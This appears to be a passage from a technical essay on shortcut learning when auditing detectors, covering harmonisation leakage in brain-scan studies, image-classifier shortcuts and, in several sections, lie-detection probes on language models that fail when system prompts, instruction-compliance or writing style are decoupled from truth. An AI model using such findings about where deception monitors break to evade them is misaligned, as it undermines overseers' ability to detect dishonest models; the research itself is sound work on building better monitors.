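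In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) measured this loss with real data. They predicted people's ages from brain scans at four sites, choosing people so that each site covered a different age range. The average error was 6.2 years without harmonisation and 15.9 years with it, because the harmonised model predicted about the same age for everyone. In a similar test with two sites, one almost entirely female and the other almost entirely male, harmonisation reduced the AUC for predicting sex from 0.97 to 0.70.

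The standard remedy is to use the label as x, so that ComBat preserves its effect. This leaks the label into the features. Collecting the terms in x in the formula above gives

β(1 − 1/δ)x,

so whenever a source's scale differs from 1, an item's harmonised features depend on its own label. Nobody knows the label of a new patient, so the procedure can't work in real use. In a test it can look excellent, and the error in the age experiment fell to 4.3 years. When Nieto and colleagues gave every site the same mix of ages, harmonisation hardly changed the error, which stayed between 6.0 and 6.3 years.

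The PrettYharmonize method harmonises data without using the true test labels. It harmonises each test item once for every possible label, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. On simulated data that contained only site effects, its balanced accuracy was between 52 and 59 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Another result makes it doubtful that the method removes the source completely. In predicting sepsis survival, PrettYharmonize had an AUC of 0.86 when almost every patient at a hospital had the same outcome, but 0.71 when the outcomes were balanced. A method that ignored the hospital should gain little from the first arrangement. Nieto and colleagues themselves attribute the same pattern in unharmonised models to the models exploiting the site. *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies* (Hillman,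 Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes filling in the missing test labels with statistical estimates, and reports that this avoids inflated scores when the outcome is unbalanced across sites.

Harmonising before splitting the data is a separate mistake, because the test items then influence the correction. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* recommends estimating ComBat's parameters on the training part of each fold and then applying them to the test part. In simulations described in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, harmonising first inflated performance more when each site had few people. Correct splitting doesn't solve the problem of preserving the label, though. It also provides no offset for a source missing from the training data, so an auditor using ComBat in a leave-one-source-out test would need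 some data from the held-out source to estimate that offset.

### Lie detectors trained against their shortcuts

In lie detection, researchers can often create the missing combinations themselves. Von Klinski and colleagues did this after finding out what earlier probes had learned. They had each of three language models answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who deny the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 responses, half of them false.

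Most of the eight earlier probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers all came with the assistant's system prompt and the false ones with a character's, so the prompt revealed the label. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. The AUC of one probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

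To find out why, they built three test sets in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** A scoring rule and a series of earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more likely.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but leaves open what the character will say.
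- **Compliance.** The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, such as putting the number in square brackets, and the wrong answer follows it.

The table shows AUCs on Llama for four of the earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained:

| Training data of the probe | Both answers after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
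| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The new probe's data | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, most earlier probes treated the obedient answer as the true one. The only earlier probe that scored well on that test had an AUC of 0 on persona belief, so every earlier probe failed at least one test on Llama.

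The new probe's training data also consist of simple true and false statements, but a third of the examples are "forced-opposite" questions, where the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" when the right answer is "Yes", or the reverse. The data include both answers, labelled by whether they are factually correct, so the true answer contradicts the instruction and the model is very unlikely to give it. A version of the probe without new topics did just as well, which suggests that the forced-opposite questions explain the improvement.

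In the other two thirds of the data, truth and obedience still go together, so obedience alone would predict two thirds of the labels. This does little harm here because truth predicts all of them, but it would matter more if the genuine cue were weak. If S predicted the label correctly two thirds of the time in the four-source example, it would still have a weight of 2 ln 2 = 1.39, not far below G's 1.69.

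Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect score on compliance is unsurprising because the training data contain the same kind of conflict. The result with the characters is better evidence, since the probe's training data did not include them. The probe was less reliable on some characters, though, with an AUC of 0.69 for a British wizard on Gemma 3 27B.

A probe can also pass all three tests and still fail in another comparison. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The researchers conclude that there are probably more confounders to find.

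### Varying the style of the training data

A less targeted approach is to vary the training data and hope that the shortcuts stop working. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on answers from Gemma 3 models told either to be honest or to lie. The probes were almost perfect on ordinary answers, but when the models had to write in styles such as a pirate's, a robot's or a poet's, the average AUC for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.485.

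Kumar then added four of the eight styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest one. He concludes that the earlier failure came entirely from narrow training data.

The comparison with 0.485 is misleading because that probe used a different layer. At the layer used in the second experiment, a probe trained without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the same unseen styles. Adding styles therefore raised the score by only about 0.06, and most of the recovery came with the change of layer. The 0.06 gain is still useful, especially for sarcastic answers, where the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.93.

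It is also unclear whether the probes detect lies. Between 29 and 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive answers may not have been lies, because the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions. On the largest model, the original probe's AUC was 0.998 for these answers and 1.000 for confirmed lies. Kumar acknowledges that the probes may be detecting the instruction to lie. Varying the style weakens any link between style and label, but the system prompt still predicts the label perfectly.

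In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the way of selecting words. The pair of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, and the set of facts only 2.5 per cent. Adding more facts to such a dataset would therefore probably do little, while adding more kinds of instruction could change the probe a lot.

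They also argue that no single probe will detect every kind of deception. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689 across ten datasets, compared with 0.797 when they picked the best of their specialised probes for each dataset. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because they chose each probe using its test results. But if different kinds of deception do leave different traces, rebalancing a mixed pool may produce a feature ranking that describes none of them well.

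### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Rebalancing works only on the links the auditor has recorded. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens to unrecorded links. They pasted pictures of city and country cars onto city or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the car 95 per cent of the time.

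One of the methods they tested discards images until the chosen shortcut no longer predicts the type of car. The table shows accuracy on data like the training set, and how many percentage points it fell when the background, the object or both didn't match the car:

| Training data | Accuracy | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
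| Balanced for the object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Balanced for the background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing for the object removed the model's reliance on it, but nearly quadrupled the loss from a mismatched background. Some of that increase may come from having less data, since this method keeps only about a tenth of the images, but two methods that kept every image also at least doubled the loss.

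Balancing for both shortcuts solved the problem but removed most of the data. Only one image in 400 had both a mismatched background and a mismatched object, so equalising all the combinations left about 1 per cent of the images. The loss of data probably explains much of the drop in accuracy to 71.1 per cent.

Li and colleagues report the same pattern for ordinary photographs, but with weaker evidence. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a watermark. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points after ordinary training and by 36 after training designed to reduce reliance on texture. The test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures.

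The same thing can happen in the four-source example if the auditor balances the label against the marker S instead of the source. Suppose every item in A and D also carries a marker T. In a model with S, T and G, the weights are 3.58, 0.81 and 1.69. Balancing within the halves of the pool with and without S lowers the weight of S to 0.11 but leaves T at 0.81, because A still has a higher share of positives than B, and D a higher share than C. T moves up from third to second place. Balancing within each source would reduce both markers' weights to 0.

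### When the source and the signal overlap

When a feature depends on the source and the property together, balancing can fail even if the auditor has recorded every source. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows this with handwritten digits that a network has to sort into small and large numbers. Each image has a strip of coloured noise at the top.

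In the simplest version, where the colour depends only on the source, balancing the label against the source raised accuracy in the worst group from 0.38 to 0.84 on data where colour and label were unrelated. After balancing, a classifier trained to recover the source from the network's internal features did no better than chance.

In another version, the strip is one colour if the number is large or the image comes from a particular source, and the other colour if neither is true. The second colour therefore always means a small number, even in a perfectly balanced pool. The network learned this shortcut, and its accuracy in the worst group was 0 when the colour no longer depended on the number. Line breaks could create a similar shortcut in a pool that merged Voznyuk and Grabovoy's abstracts and introductions. A model that can recognise which set a text comes from could use line breaks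 to predict the label correctly in both, even if the labels were balanced within each set.

Schrouff and colleagues found that adding a penalty for revealing the source within each class helped with the overlapping colour. But when the images had a second, unrecorded shortcut, the same penalty reduced the worst group's accuracy to chance. They suggest the network had switched to relying entirely on the second shortcut. Combining corrections is therefore not necessarily safer than using one.

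They also tested a case where the label depends on the text, rather than the text on the label, using ratings of how helpful product reviews are. Balancing made the model's performance more even across groups, but it also created a new link between the source and the genuine signal. By their analysis, this link can make a model trained on the balanced data worse than one trained on the original data with a suitable penalty.

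### Reading the new ranking

The new ranking describes the retrained model, not the original detector. It shows which features the model learns to use when the source alone no longer helps predict the label. Comparing it with the old ranking is useful if both use the same attribution method, feature groups and reference set.

It is best to compare the attributions as well as the ranks, because a feature's rank can change when its attribution does not. In the four-source example, G rises from second to first only because the attribution of S falls from 1.73 to 0. G's average attribution is 0.85 in both models. If it had doubled, the auditor would need to ask whether the shortcut had been hiding a genuine cue or G had become a substitute for the shortcut. Holding out sources again or editing the feature can help to distinguish these two cases.

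A feature that drops sharply in the ranking was probably important because it revealed the source, but it may still help detect the property. Harmonisation without the label can remove part of a genuine cue's signal and so lower its rank. A drop is easier to interpret after reweighting, which leaves each item's features unchanged.

A feature that keeps its rank after rebalancing is useful for something other than revealing the source's share of positives. It may be a genuine signal or an artefact that occurs within every source, such as the system prompt in Kumar's data. It could also be a correction, like the empty corner of the X-ray, which ranked level with the lungs even though both hospitals had the same share of positives.

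Small changes in rank may be chance, particularly if rebalancing has left much less usable data. A simple control is to train several models, each on a random sample of about 1,840 items from the original pool, without balancing the samples. If a feature's rank varies as much between these models as it changed after rebalancing, the change is weak evidence of an effect of the source. The change in S's rank is far too large to be chance.
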